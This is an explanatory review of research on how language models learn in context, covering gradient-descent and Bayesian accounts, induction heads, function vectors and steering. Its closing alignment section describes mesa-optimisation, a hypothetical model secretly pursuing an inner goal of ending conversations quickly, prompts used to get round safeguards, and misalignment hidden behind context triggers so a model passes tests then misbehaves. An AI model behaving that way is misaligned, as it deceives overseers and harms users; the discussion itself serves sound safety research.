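von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how one layer of attention can do one step of gradient descent on the demonstrations. The step adjusts a second, much smaller model that exists only in the network's activations. In the simplest case the small model is a line through zero, *y* = *wx*, with a single adjustable number *w*. One step of gradient descent changes *w* to

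$$w' = w - \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (w x_i - y_i)\, x_i$$

where the *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the inputs and outputs of the *N* demonstrations and *η* sets the size of the step. Suppose the prompt gives 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and asks about 3. Starting from *w* = 0, the errors are −2 and −4, and the average of error times input is −5. With *η* = 0.2, *w* becomes 1 and the prediction is 3. The right answer is 6, so one step gets halfway there.

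When *w* starts at zero, the prediction for a new input rearranges to

$$w' x_{\text{new}} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \,(x_i \, x_{\text{new}})$$

This is the kind of sum an attention layer computes. The layer compares the new token with each earlier token by multiplying them, then adds up information from the earlier tokens in proportion to the result. In the example, it computes 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. The value of *w* doesn't have to appear anywhere. The layer also subtracts from each demonstration's output the part it has now accounted for, which leaves 1 and 2. A second layer does the same with these remainders, adding 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5 and bringing the prediction to 4.5. Each further layer halves the remaining error.

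To find out whether training produces such a network, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single attention layer on random regression problems. After a correction for scale, its weights matched the ones they had worked out by hand. Its errors also matched those of gradient descent, even on inputs larger than any it had seen in training. Networks with two or five layers did better than plain gradient descent, and a variant of gradient descent that also rescales the inputs described their behavior well. The researchers had removed softmax, the function that normally turns the comparisons into proportions, from the attention layer, and the match was worse with it. They expected their findings to explain only part of how in-context learning works.

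Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, trained more standard transformers on similar problems and found that the best description depended on the number of layers. One-layer networks were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, which fits a line while keeping its coefficients small. Those with eight or more matched ordinary least squares, which finds the line with the smallest squared error. The researchers could also read quantities used by these methods in the network's activations, with the sum of inputs times outputs (10 in the example) readable at around layer 7 and the fitted coefficients at around layer 12.

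These quantities are not evidence for gradient descent in particular, because other ways of fitting a line use them too. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that such networks instead use a second-order method, which takes into account how the slope of the error changes as well as the slope itself. The experiments are good evidence that small transformers learn to fit lines properly, but it is less clear which procedure they use.

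### Does it carry over to real language models?

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022), Damai Dai and colleagues made the bolder claim that, in real language models, reading demonstrations has an effect like fine-tuning the model on them. Their evidence was that prompting and fine-tuning changed the model's activations in similar directions. Deutch, Magar and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 1.3-billion-parameter model in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) and found that the score used to measure this similarity was misleading.

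The score was computed on rescaled activations, and rescaling alone can create similarity. Deutch and colleagues calculated that two unrelated random changes, if large enough, would score 0.25. Without the rescaling, the model's average score fell from 0.19 to 0.10. They also found that an untrained model, which cannot do in-context learning, scored at least as high as the trained model on four of five datasets. On a second measure, which compares where the model's attention goes, the trained model scored clearly higher on three of the five. The comparison with the untrained model therefore undermines the first measure more than the second.

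Deutch and colleagues also pointed out that fine-tuning adjusts each layer using error signals from later layers, whereas a model reading a prompt passes information only forward. When they used a version of fine-tuning without backward signals between layers, the average score rose to only 0.17. These objections apply to Dai and colleagues' claim that in-context learning resembles gradient descent on the language model's own parameters. They don't rule out von Oswald and colleagues' claim that the activations contain a small model, which the layers fit to the demonstrations by gradient descent.

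Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected to the small-model version as well. The networks in those experiments trained only on regression problems in the same format as the test, while language models train on ordinary text. Some of the weight matrices that von Oswald and colleagues worked out by hand are also much sparser than real ones. In a model with the dimensions of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in these matrices would have to be zero.

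Shen and colleagues argue that in-context learning differs from gradient descent because it is sensitive to the order of the demonstrations, whereas gradient descent averages the error over all of them, so their order cannot matter. Deutch and colleagues replied that this is easy to fix by applying gradient descent to the demonstrations one after another, as Dai and colleagues had done. The fix is only partial, because Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning in LLaMA-7B with two common order-dependent variants of gradient descent, and in-context learning was still significantly more sensitive to order.

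They also compared results directly, by giving LLaMA-7B up to eight demonstrations in its prompt or fine-tuning it on the same ones. In-context learning was usually more accurate. Fine-tuning on eight labelled news articles gave 42% accuracy on a topic-classification dataset, and reaching 69% took 512 articles. This is good evidence that a handful of demonstrations does something different from a short round of fine-tuning, but weaker evidence against a small model hidden in the activations. To test for one, the researchers guessed where it might be and fine-tuned part of a single layer, either in the middle of the network or near its end. They acknowledged that they could not search every subset of the parameters.

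Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, made a more modest claim about prompts that contain earlier answers with scores and ask for a better one. They proved that an attention layer with suitable weights can add up the earlier answers in proportion to their scores, much as a reinforcement-learning algorithm would. They called this a structural analogy and did not claim that real models use the same weights. In five open models, the scores in the prompt shifted probability toward the high-scoring answers, with rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.74 on reading and mathematics tasks. Shuffling the scores reduced the correlations to about zero, so the models were using the scores. The results are weaker evidence about the algorithm, because the prompts asked for a higher-scoring answer and any model that followed the instruction would probably show a similar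 pattern.

### Choosing a known task, then adjusting it

Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, extended the Bayesian account to cover task learning as well as retrieval. In their mathematical model, pretraining consists of regression tasks that come in groups, and the tasks in a group vary around a typical one. They worked out what an ideal predictor would do with a new prompt. Its prediction for an input *x* is

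$$\hat{y} = \Big\langle x, \; \sum_{m} \tilde{\pi}_m \tilde{w}_m \Big\rangle$$

where π̃ₘ is the probability of group *m* after the demonstrations, and *w̃*ₘ is the best estimate of the task if it belongs to that group. The angle brackets mean multiplying the input by the coefficients and adding up. Retrieval, in this model, means that the demonstrations mainly change the probabilities of the groups. Task learning means that they mainly move the estimates away from the typical tasks and toward the demonstrations.

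An example with one coefficient shows why retrieval comes first. Suppose each task is *y* = *wx*. In one group of tasks *w* is close to 1 and in the other it is close to −1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both. The outputs have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The prompt comes from an unusual task with *w* = 0.5, and every demonstration is 1 → 0.5. A single demonstration makes the positive group 31 times likelier than the negative one, which is enough to choose the group, but it moves the estimate of *w* within that group only from 1 to 0.93. Learning how this task differs from the others in its group takes dozens of demonstrations, with the estimate reaching 0.6 after 25 and 0.53 after 100.

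This also means that a few demonstrations can make a model perform worse if they lead it to retrieve the wrong task. Lin and Lee gave GPT-3.5 the question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, followed by "What is the color of banana?" They wanted a translation, but GPT-3.5 answered the question in Korean, saying that bananas are yellow. They suggest something similar happened when GPT-3 did worse on LAMBADA with one demonstration than with none.

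One experiment tested GPT-4 on an altered version of addition, with ordinary addition as the task to retrieve and the altered version as the task to learn.

| Demonstrations of altered addition | Answers that fit ordinary addition | Answers that fit altered addition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0% |
| 1 | 64% | 2% |
| 2 | 66% | 4% |
| 4 | 51% | 40% |
| 8 | 21% | 76% |
| 16 | 15% | 83% |

After two demonstrations of an altered form of addition, GPT-4 still mostly did ordinary addition. It switched to the altered version somewhere between four and eight demonstrations. Lin and Lee also extended Min and colleagues' random-label experiment beyond 32 demonstrations, using models with longer context windows. Errors began to rise after far fewer demonstrations than with true labels, as expected if a model eventually starts to fit the random labels.

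A few demonstrations meant to steer a model toward an unusual task may therefore make it more confident in the usual one. The number of demonstrations needed depends on the model and the task, and GPT-4's numbers are for a single arithmetic task. The mathematical model assumes pretraining on linear tasks and an ideal predictor, so it does not describe how a real network arrives at its answer.

### How varied the pretraining tasks are

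Whether a network learns to recognise known tasks or to work out new ones depends partly on how many tasks it trains on. Raventós and colleagues (2023) studied this with linear regression. Shen and colleagues describe the 2023 result as a shift in the algorithm the network learns as the tasks become more diverse.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied the shift in more detail with Markov chains, which are rules that give the probability of each next symbol from the current one. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of chains over ten symbols. Such a network can predict well by recognising which chain produced a sequence and using its stored probabilities for that chain. It can also predict without them, by counting which symbols followed the current one earlier in the sequence. If the symbol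 7 followed eight of the last ten 3s, the network gives 7 a probability of about 80% after the next 3. Recognising a chain takes a shorter sequence, but counting also works on chains that the network has never seen.

Networks trained on few chains memorised them and could not predict new ones, while those trained on many suddenly learned to count. With an intermediate number, networks learned to count but lost the ability with further training as they memorised the chains. Gibson and colleagues explain the lower boundary, above which networks learn to count, as the result of a race between two parts of the network that develop at different speeds. They suggest that above the upper boundary, networks keep counting however long they train because they can no longer store all the chains.

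Language models train on far more varied material, and nobody knows where these boundaries lie for a real task. But the middle case is a reason for caution, because a model that can learn new tasks from its prompt might rely more on memorised ones after further training on the same material, at least when the new tasks resemble the old ones.

Gibson and colleagues compared their networks with four Bayesian predictors. Recognising a chain is the right strategy for a Bayesian who knows the exact set of training chains, while counting is right for one who knows only the general process that generated them. Both retrieval and task learning can therefore be described as Bayesian inference, with different priors.

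### Why both accounts can be true

Two programs can sort the same list into the same order by different steps. Describing the result does not conflict with describing the steps. Akyürek and colleagues made this distinction explicitly, borrowing it from David Marr, who proposed separate levels of analysis for information processing in the brain.

Their experiments with noisy demonstrations show how the two descriptions fit together. They added random errors to the outputs and drew the true coefficients from a bell curve centred on zero. The Bayesian estimate of the coefficients is then

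$$\hat{w} = (\lambda I + X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top Y, \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 / \tau^2$$

where *X* and *Y* hold the inputs and outputs of the demonstrations, *I* is the identity matrix, σ² is the variance of the noise and τ² is the variance of the prior. The same formula gives ridge regression, with λ as the penalty on large coefficients. At every noise level the researchers tried, the version of ridge regression closest to the network's predictions was the one with the Bayesian penalty.

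In the example with 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, if the noise and the prior both have a variance of 1, the estimate is 10/(5 + 1) = 1.67, and the prediction for 3 is 5. A network could arrive at 1.67 by solving the formula or by running gradient descent on the squared error plus the penalty until it converges, and we could not tell from its predictions which it had done. The single step of gradient descent that gave *w* = 1 also matches a Bayesian estimate, 10/(5 + 5) = 1, which assumes that the noise has five times the variance of the prior. Starting from zero and stopping early has much the same effect as a prior that favours small coefficients.

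So evidence of gradient descent in a network's layers would not refute the Bayesian account, and predictions that match the Bayesian answer do not show which algorithm the network uses. Either account can still be wrong. A one-layer network is too limited to reach the Bayesian answer to these problems, and a Bayesian account that ignores the order of the demonstrations misses a real effect.

Researchers can also make the Bayesian account fit almost anything if they choose the prior after seeing the predictions. The small experiments avoid this because the researchers chose the training tasks and so know the prior. Nobody can write down the prior of a model trained on trillions of words, so researchers have to estimate it from the model's behaviour, as Akata and colleagues did when they looked for the kernel that best fitted Qwen-3's predictions. A prior estimated this way needs testing on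 new prompts.

The Bayesian account is currently more useful for steering than the learning-algorithm account because it identifies what developers can change, which is the evidence in the prompt and, through fine-tuning, the prior. It also predicts that a task will need more demonstrations if the model assigns it a low prior probability. Knowing the algorithm would matter most where its output differs from the Bayesian answer, for instance when reordering the same demonstrations changes the result, but no one has yet identified the algorithm in a large language model.

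## Which parts of the network retrieve, and which learn?

Researchers don't know the algorithm behind in-context learning, but they have located some of the parts of a language model that do it, mostly attention heads. A model has hundreds or thousands of heads, and removing the right few percent can severely impair its in-context learning. Some of these important heads help the model recognise the task and its possible answers, and others favour the right answer over the wrong ones. This division is similar, but not identical, to the one between retrieval and task learning.

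Researchers test whether a model needs a head by ablating it, which means replacing its output with something uninformative, such as its average over many prompts. They then check how much worse the model does. They investigate what information a head or layer carries by copying its activations from one run of the model into another and seeing how the answer changes.

### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If "Marta" appears again in a document that has mentioned "Marta Green", an induction head makes "Green" more likely as the next word.

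This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies some information about the previous token into each token's activations, so the activations at "Green" include information about "Marta". When the model reaches "Marta" again, the later head, called the induction head, searches the text for a token whose activations include that information. It finds "Green" and raises the probability that it comes next. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in pretraining. Olsson and colleagues therefore identified induction heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised word pairs would not help.

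In a prompt with labelled film reviews, each label might follow "Sentiment:". At the final colon, an induction head attends to the labels that followed the earlier colons. This can make "positive" and "negative" the likely answers, but it doesn't determine which of them fits the new review. A fuzzier induction head, which matches similar passages as well as identical ones, could find the label of the most similar review. Olsson and colleagues proposed that heads of this kind account for most in-context learning in models of any size.

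"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed early, when in-context learning suddenly improved. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models the evidence was only correlational, as the researchers acknowledged. They also used an unusual measure of in-context learning, which was how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. That score covers any use of earlier text, and doing a task from demonstrations is a small part of it.

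### A task in a single vector

In 2023 two teams independently found that a model's activations contain a compact summary of the task shown in its demonstrations. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave a model demonstrations such as "Apple → Red" and "Lime → Green", followed by a dummy query, "Plum →". They copied the activations at the last arrow from a middle layer. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" with no demonstrations and replaced the activations at the arrow in the same layer with the copied ones. If the model answers "Yellow", the copied activations must have carried the task, because they came from a prompt that didn't mention corn.

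Across 18 simple tasks and seven models with up to 30 billion parameters, this procedure kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy the models had with demonstrations. With neither demonstrations nor the vector, they reached only 10 to 20% accuracy. In another test, the demonstrations showed one task (a → b, the next letter) while the vector came from a different one (a → A, the capital letter). The model followed the vector 77% of the time, so its later layers rely mainly on the summary even when the demonstrations are available.

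Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the summary to particular heads. They first recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct demonstrations. Then they shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, which made the model less likely to answer correctly, and put back one head's normal output at a time. A head's effect is the amount by which this raises the probability of the right answer:

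$$\text{effect}(a) = p(y \mid \tilde{s},\; a := \bar{a}) - p(y \mid \tilde{s}), \qquad v = \sum_{a \in A} \bar{a}$$

Here *s̃* is the shuffled prompt, *y* is the right answer and *ā* is the normal output of head *a*. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 20% on the shuffled prompt, and restoring one head's normal output raises it to 35%, that head's effect is 15 percentage points. The researchers took the set *A* of the 10 heads with the largest effects, out of 448 in GPT-J, and summed their normal outputs to get the function vector *v*. They then added *v* to the model's activations about a third of the way through the network.

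| Model | No demonstrations | With vector | Shuffled demonstrations | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These are averages over six tasks, such as giving antonyms or naming capital cities. They include only questions the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The vectors also work in ordinary prose. GPT-J completes "The word 'daily' means" with "every day", but with the English-to-French vector added, it writes "tous les jours".

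Todd and colleagues think the vector triggers a procedure that later layers carry out, because adding it in late layers had little effect. Such a trigger can work for French only if the model has already learned the language. Function vectors are therefore good evidence about how models retrieve tasks, but weaker evidence about how they learn new ones.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) compared the two cases in small transformers trained from scratch. In one experiment, each training sequence was a series of rolls of one biased die from a fixed set. When a sequence came from one of those dice, the network's activations were a mixture of the vectors for the known dice, weighted approximately by the Bayesian probability of each die given the rolls so far. For a die outside the set, the network could still predict well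 by tracking how often each face had come up. It stored those counts in directions nearly perpendicular to the vectors for the known dice, and it developed these directions only if it had trained on enough different dice.

If large models work the same way, mixing vectors for known tasks will not steer them to a truly new task. Yan and colleagues found that task information in 12 pretrained language models is concentrated in the middle layers, as it was in their small networks, but this is a much looser match than the one they found with dice.

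### Which heads matter in larger models?

Some researchers claimed that induction heads were the main mechanism of in-context learning, while others claimed that function vectors were. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested both claims in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ranked every head by how strongly it behaved as an induction head and by how much it contributed to function vectors. Then they ablated the top heads of each kind and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations.

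Ablating function-vector heads did more damage than ablating induction heads, and the difference grew with model size. The damage from ablating induction heads was also misleading, because removing many of them removed some function-vector heads too. Few heads were near the top of both rankings, and in seven of the models none were, but a typical function-vector head still scored higher as an induction head than 90 to 95% of all heads. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random ones.

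The result reversed on Olsson and colleagues' measure. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads, although the difference shrank as models grew. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using the name "in-context learning" for two abilities. Function-vector heads matter more for steering with demonstrations.

Yin and Steinhardt also examined seven models saved at different points in training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and no head changed in the other direction. They suggest that the simpler mechanism helps a network acquire the more complex one, but they haven't tested this by preventing induction heads from forming.

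However, the ranking of heads depends on the method. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads by how far their output on a task's prompts differs from the output expected from ordinary text. On one language task, only two of its top ten heads were also in the top ten by Todd and colleagues' method.

### Recognition heads and learning heads

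Function vectors do not separate recognising a task from learning its mapping. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Haolin Yang, Cho and Inoue looked for separate attention heads responsible for these two abilities, which Pan and colleagues had measured with random and abstract labels.

Their method uses the last step of a language model's computation, which compares the activations with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. The closer the match, the more probable the token. The vectors for "positive" and "negative" define a plane in a space with many more dimensions. A head whose output lies mostly in that plane makes the labels as a group more probable than other words. A head whose output points from the wrong label toward the right one, within the plane, makes the right label more probable than the wrong one. The researchers gave each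 head *a* a score for recognition and a score for learning:

$$R(a) = \lVert P a \rVert, \qquad L(a) = \frac{a \cdot (u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}})}{\lVert P a \rVert}$$

*P* projects the head's output onto the plane, and the *u*'s are the stored vectors for the two labels. If there are several wrong labels, the numerator is an average over them.

In a simplified example with three dimensions, "positive" is (1, 0, 0), "negative" is (0, 1, 0), the third dimension stands for everything else, and the right answer is "positive". A head with the output (3, 3, 1) has a recognition score of √18, or 4.2, and a learning score of 0, because it raises both labels equally. A head with the output (1, −1, 4) has a recognition score of 1.4 and a learning score of 1.4, the highest possible for that recognition score, because all of its output within the plane favours "positive" over "negative".

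The researchers scored the heads of six models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, on seven classification datasets, using eight demonstrations per prompt. They then removed the top 3% of each kind, which is about 30 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3 8B. In that model, removing the recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed too. Removing the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but reduced the share of valid labels by only about 10%, so the model still usually gave a valid label but chose the wrong one more often.

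The effects of changing the demonstrations were consistent with these roles. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the example texts, leaving no mapping to learn, removing the learning heads had little effect, while removing the recognition heads still ruined the answers. When they swapped the labels, removing the learning heads raised accuracy. This suggests the heads had been passing on the swapped mapping, and without them the model fell back on the usual one.

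A high score alone doesn't show that a "learning head" uses the demonstrated mapping, so the name is still generous. Any head that favours the right label scores well, and with ordinary labels a head can do that using what the model learned in pretraining. Learning heads also attend mainly to the new input, while recognition heads attend more to the labels in the demonstrations. The best evidence that learning heads use the demonstrated mapping comes from the swapped labels.

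The ablations also show only that a model needs certain heads, not that those heads are the whole mechanism, because a head may depend on information that dozens of other parts have prepared. Adding the heads' output to a new prompt is a useful second test because it shows what the output can do without the demonstrations.

### Why different heads steer different tasks

The researchers summed the outputs of the recognition heads, as Todd and colleagues had done for function vectors, and separately summed those of the learning heads. They then added each resulting vector to the activations halfway through the network, in prompts with no demonstrations. On the classification datasets, the recognition vector brought Llama 3 8B to about the accuracy it had with demonstrations. The learning vector helped much less.

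Without demonstrations, a model asked for the sentiment of a review fails mainly because it may continue with almost anything instead of giving one of the labels. Once the recognition vector makes the labels likely, the model can often choose the right one using what it learned in training.

The result was the opposite when the task was to write a short positive or negative film review, with the learning vector doing much better than the recognition vector. Another language model rated the reviews from 0 to 10 for coherence and for matching the requested sentiment. A review has no fixed list of possible answers, so narrowing the choice helps little, and the model has to keep expressing the requested sentiment in whatever words it writes. The learning vector also did better on book reviews with a wider range of sentiments, such as "captivating" and "anticlimactic".

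There were exceptions. In the two Qwen models, both vectors worked about equally well for classification, perhaps because these models already did fairly well without demonstrations. In Yi-34B, the largest model, steering made the film reviews worse. The researchers identified the heads for writing indirectly. Since a review can start with any word, they scored heads by their effect on the words "positive" and "negative", and assumed that the same heads would matter for the review.

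Recognition heads were similar across datasets, while learning heads varied a lot. In the Llama models, removing the recognition heads found on one set of film reviews also reduced accuracy to nearly zero on three other datasets. A recognition vector may therefore be easier to reuse, while steering toward a particular mapping probably requires finding the heads for that mapping.

The researchers also found that induction heads are mostly recognition heads, and that removing them has similar effects. This seems to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads hardly matter when function-vector heads are left intact. But the new study didn't leave function-vector heads intact, and it defined induction heads by how much attention they pay to the labels in the demonstrations. Heads chosen that way are likely to be good at recognising labels, whether or not they copy repeated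 sequences.

An induction head's contribution also depends on the task. Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits of their two-layer networks and found an induction head in those that count which symbol tends to follow the current one. In the networks that had memorised the training chains, the second layer instead pools the whole sequence into a representation of which chain produced it. The induction head does the task learning in their experiment because, with Markov chains, looking up what followed the current symbol earlier gives the network the mapping it needs. With film reviews, the same lookup gives only the list of labels.

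### Competition during pretraining

The two abilities do not always improve together. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tested the final version and 16 intermediate versions of each of several models, including six sizes of Pythia with up to 12 billion parameters. They measured both abilities on 16 datasets, using Pan and colleagues' label tests.

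They counted an interval between two versions as competition if one ability improved while the other got worse, each by more than one percentage point. Every model had such intervals, and in some they made up more than half of pretraining. They measured the intensity of competition as the loss in one ability divided by the gain in the other, so a gain of four points in learning and a loss of two in recognition gives 0.5. Models with more intense competition tended to end up worse at in-context learning (correlation −0.59). Among the Pythia models, the larger ones generally had less intense competition, perhaps because they have room for both abilities.

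The evidence for a trade-off is suggestive but not strong. Two scores that fluctuate independently will move in opposite directions up to half the time, so only the highest rates clearly need another explanation. A correlation of that size among so few models could also be due to chance. The most useful finding is that a model's final version may not be its best at either ability. Combining the predictions of the version best at recognition with those of the version best at learning let two small models beat a single model with more than twice as many parameters.

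### Using this evidence to steer

Someone who can only write prompts can still use the way the answers fail to guess what to change. If the model gives answers outside the permitted set, it has probably not recognised the task, and a list of permitted answers or a few demonstrations should help. If the answers are valid but wrong, the model needs better evidence about the mapping, such as additional correct demonstrations or a clearer explanation of the rule. These guesses are reasonable because the ablations produced the same two patterns, though other faults can cause them too.

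Research on how function vectors form also gives a reason to choose demonstrations carefully. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectured that such vectors are linear combinations of the demonstrations. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested a similar idea, mainly on Google's Gemma 2 2B, in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026). They extracted a vector from each demonstration separately by blocking the model's access to the others. A weighted sum of these vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector from the whole prompt (average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction). The sum also kept most of the whole-prompt vector's steering effect.

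The function-vector heads attended more to unambiguous demonstrations, even when two thirds of the demonstrations were ambiguous. In a task that capitalises words, for example, "cat → Cat" fits only capitalising, while "Paris → Paris" also fits plain copying. When no demonstrations were ambiguous, the heads favoured later ones, though less so in longer prompts. This may partly explain Kossen and colleagues' finding that order matters. For a short prompt, it makes sense to use demonstrations that rule out the most likely wrong task and to put the clearest one last, but the researchers did not test this as a way of writing prompts for larger models.

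People with access to a model's activations can also replace the demonstrations with a vector, which takes up no room in the context window. They can sometimes build a vector for a task without any demonstrations of it. Todd and colleagues took the vector for naming the capital of the first country in a list, added the one for copying the last item and subtracted the one for copying the first. With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten demonstrations. The same arithmetic gave only 7% accuracy for antonyms and 6% for translation into French, so a vector built this way has to be tested on the intended task.

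Many of these experiments scored only the first token of the answer, which may not be enough for steering longer text. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a small transformer on number sequences that were cut into pieces and mixed together, with a label at the start of each piece. The network learned to continue a resumed sequence well before it learned to use the label to make the first prediction, and it used separate circuits for the two. Checkpoints of the language model OLMo showed the same order on a translation task, where the model learned to predict the second token of the answer earlier in training than the first. A model that fails to start the intended task may therefore still be able to continue it if given the first word.

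## Why would the answer matter for alignment?

Developers cannot test a model on every prompt before they release it. If they knew how in-context learning works, they might be able to predict how the model would respond to untested prompts. This is why Anwar and colleagues include in-context learning among 18 foundational challenges for the safety of language models. Some people who work on alignment also make a much less secure claim, that a model that only retrieves tasks would be easier to align than one that learns them.

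### The argument in steps

1. The contents of a prompt can change how a model behaves after its developer has finished training it. Anwar and colleagues point out that people use this to direct models and build agents, and also to get round safeguards.
2. Without knowing how in-context learning works, developers can't reliably predict these changes. Anwar and colleagues warn that a context might give a model a dangerous ability or weaken its safety training.
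3. Tests cannot fill the gap by themselves, because they cover only the contexts that the testers tried. Anwar and colleagues compare the problem to designing bridges and aircraft, where safety depends heavily on understanding the physics.
4. Some people who work on alignment add that retrieval would be good news. If a prompt can only select from what training put into the model, developers can look for bad behaviours there before release.
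5. They regard an inner learning algorithm as bad news. A prompt could then lead to behaviour that training never produced, and the algorithm might work toward an objective of its own.

The part of the argument that comes from Anwar and colleagues holds whatever the mechanism turns out to be. The claims about retrieval and inner learning need more support, and much of the worry behind them comes from the idea of mesa-optimisation.

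### An optimiser inside the model

Pretraining is an optimisation process that produces a program nobody wrote by hand. That program could itself work by optimising, that is, by searching for whatever best meets some objective. Researchers call this mesa-optimisation, a term that Anwar and colleagues trace to Hubinger and colleagues (2019).

The danger is that there are then two objectives. Developers choose the outer one, but the inner one emerges from training, which scores only the model's outputs. Suppose a company trains a customer-service model on ratings, and the easiest problems take the shortest conversations. A model with the inner objective of ending conversations quickly would earn nearly the same ratings as one that aimed to solve problems, so training would do little to correct it. The difference would appear after release, when the model rushed a customer with a complicated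 insurance claim.

In-context learning is relevant here because small transformers can run something like a learning algorithm on the demonstrations in their prompts. Anwar and colleagues cite a proof that a single transformer can choose between algorithms depending on the prompt. They leave open whether models trained to predict ordinary text run such algorithms, and which inner objectives a transformer can support.

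The regression experiments are not evidence for the alarming kind of mesa-optimiser, which would have the same objective in every conversation, one that neither the developer nor the person writing the prompt had chosen. In the experiments, the inner objective was to reduce the error on the demonstrations, so it depended on the prompt. A network that fits a line to 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 has a different objective as soon as the prompt changes.

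### What each answer would mean in practice

If models only retrieve, the pretraining data limits what a prompt can bring out, and removing harmful text is a direct way to remove harmful behaviour. If they also learn, a prompt can supply some of what the developer filtered out. Developers would then also care about which features of the data make a model good at learning from context. Anwar and colleagues list three candidates: the diversity of tasks, words occurring in bursts, and language building larger structures out of smaller ones. Most of the evidence comes from simple settings, and it is not yet clear which of these features matter in web text.

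The answer would also affect which demonstrations to choose. If the model uses them to retrieve a task it already knows, one or two recognisable examples may be enough, and the main risk is that they cue a similar task instead. If the model learns the task from them, they act as a small training set, so they need to be correct and to cover the cases that matter.

Some advice holds under either mechanism. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) studied models that had become misaligned through further training. Adding general examples of good behaviour to the training data did not remove the problem, but adding examples from the test domain did. Putting good demonstrations from that domain in the prompt also reduced the misalignment substantially. An example from the right domain is both a better cue and a better lesson, so the result fits both mechanisms. It suggests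 that a company deploying a model for medical questions should show it good medical answers rather than general examples of good behaviour.

Testing before release is difficult under both answers, for different reasons. If a model retrieves, a test finds a behaviour only when its prompt contains the right cue. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) similarly argues that common interventions can hide misalignment in fine-tuned models behind triggers in the context. Such a model could pass its tests and then misbehave when a trigger appears.

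If a model learns in context, its abilities also depend on what people give it to read. Anwar and colleagues mention that Gemini 1.5 could translate into Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, after reading teaching materials on it. A test without those materials would have missed this ability. Later work suggests that the example translations in the materials helped more than the grammar explanations. Either way, tests for dangerous abilities would have to include documents that users might supply.

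According to Anwar and colleagues, when a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, it may have misunderstood what the tester wanted, or safety training may have suppressed an ability it still has. They conclude that prompting can reveal an ability but cannot prove a model lacks one.

Long contexts matter most if models learn from them, because a model may then be able to do things at the end of a long context that it could not do at the start. Tests with short prompts would miss these abilities. If a model only retrieves tasks it already knows, more text adds little once it has identified the task, although a later passage may cue a different one. Millière calls long contexts a double-edged sword because they leave room for a more detailed system prompt but also for a user who is working against it.

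### Does so much depend on the difference?

One objection is that retrieval does not limit a model to behaviours it has already shown. In the Bayesian account, the possible tasks can include a role that is new to the model. A prompt can raise the probability of that role, and the model can then fill it by combining things it learned separately.

Petrov (2025) tested how far such combining can go in *Universal In-context Approximation*, an Oxford doctoral thesis. Petrov pretrained a transformer on four tasks with lists of numbers: sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two. With the parameters frozen, Petrov then searched for the best prefix, a set of vectors inserted before the input at every layer. A prefix can do anything a text prompt can, and more. With one prefix, the model sorted a list and added one to each item with 93% accuracy, although it had never seen the two tasks together.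 When the task was to replace each number with the number of times it occurs in the list, the best prefix found reached only 1% accuracy. A small fine-tuning update with the same number of parameters as the prefix taught that task to a similar model with 92% accuracy.

So a model can produce a new behaviour by combining old skills, which is hard to classify as either retrieval or learning. A developer who searched the pretraining data for the combined task would not find it. The thesis warns that these are toy tasks, and that language models learn far more complex skills from their data.

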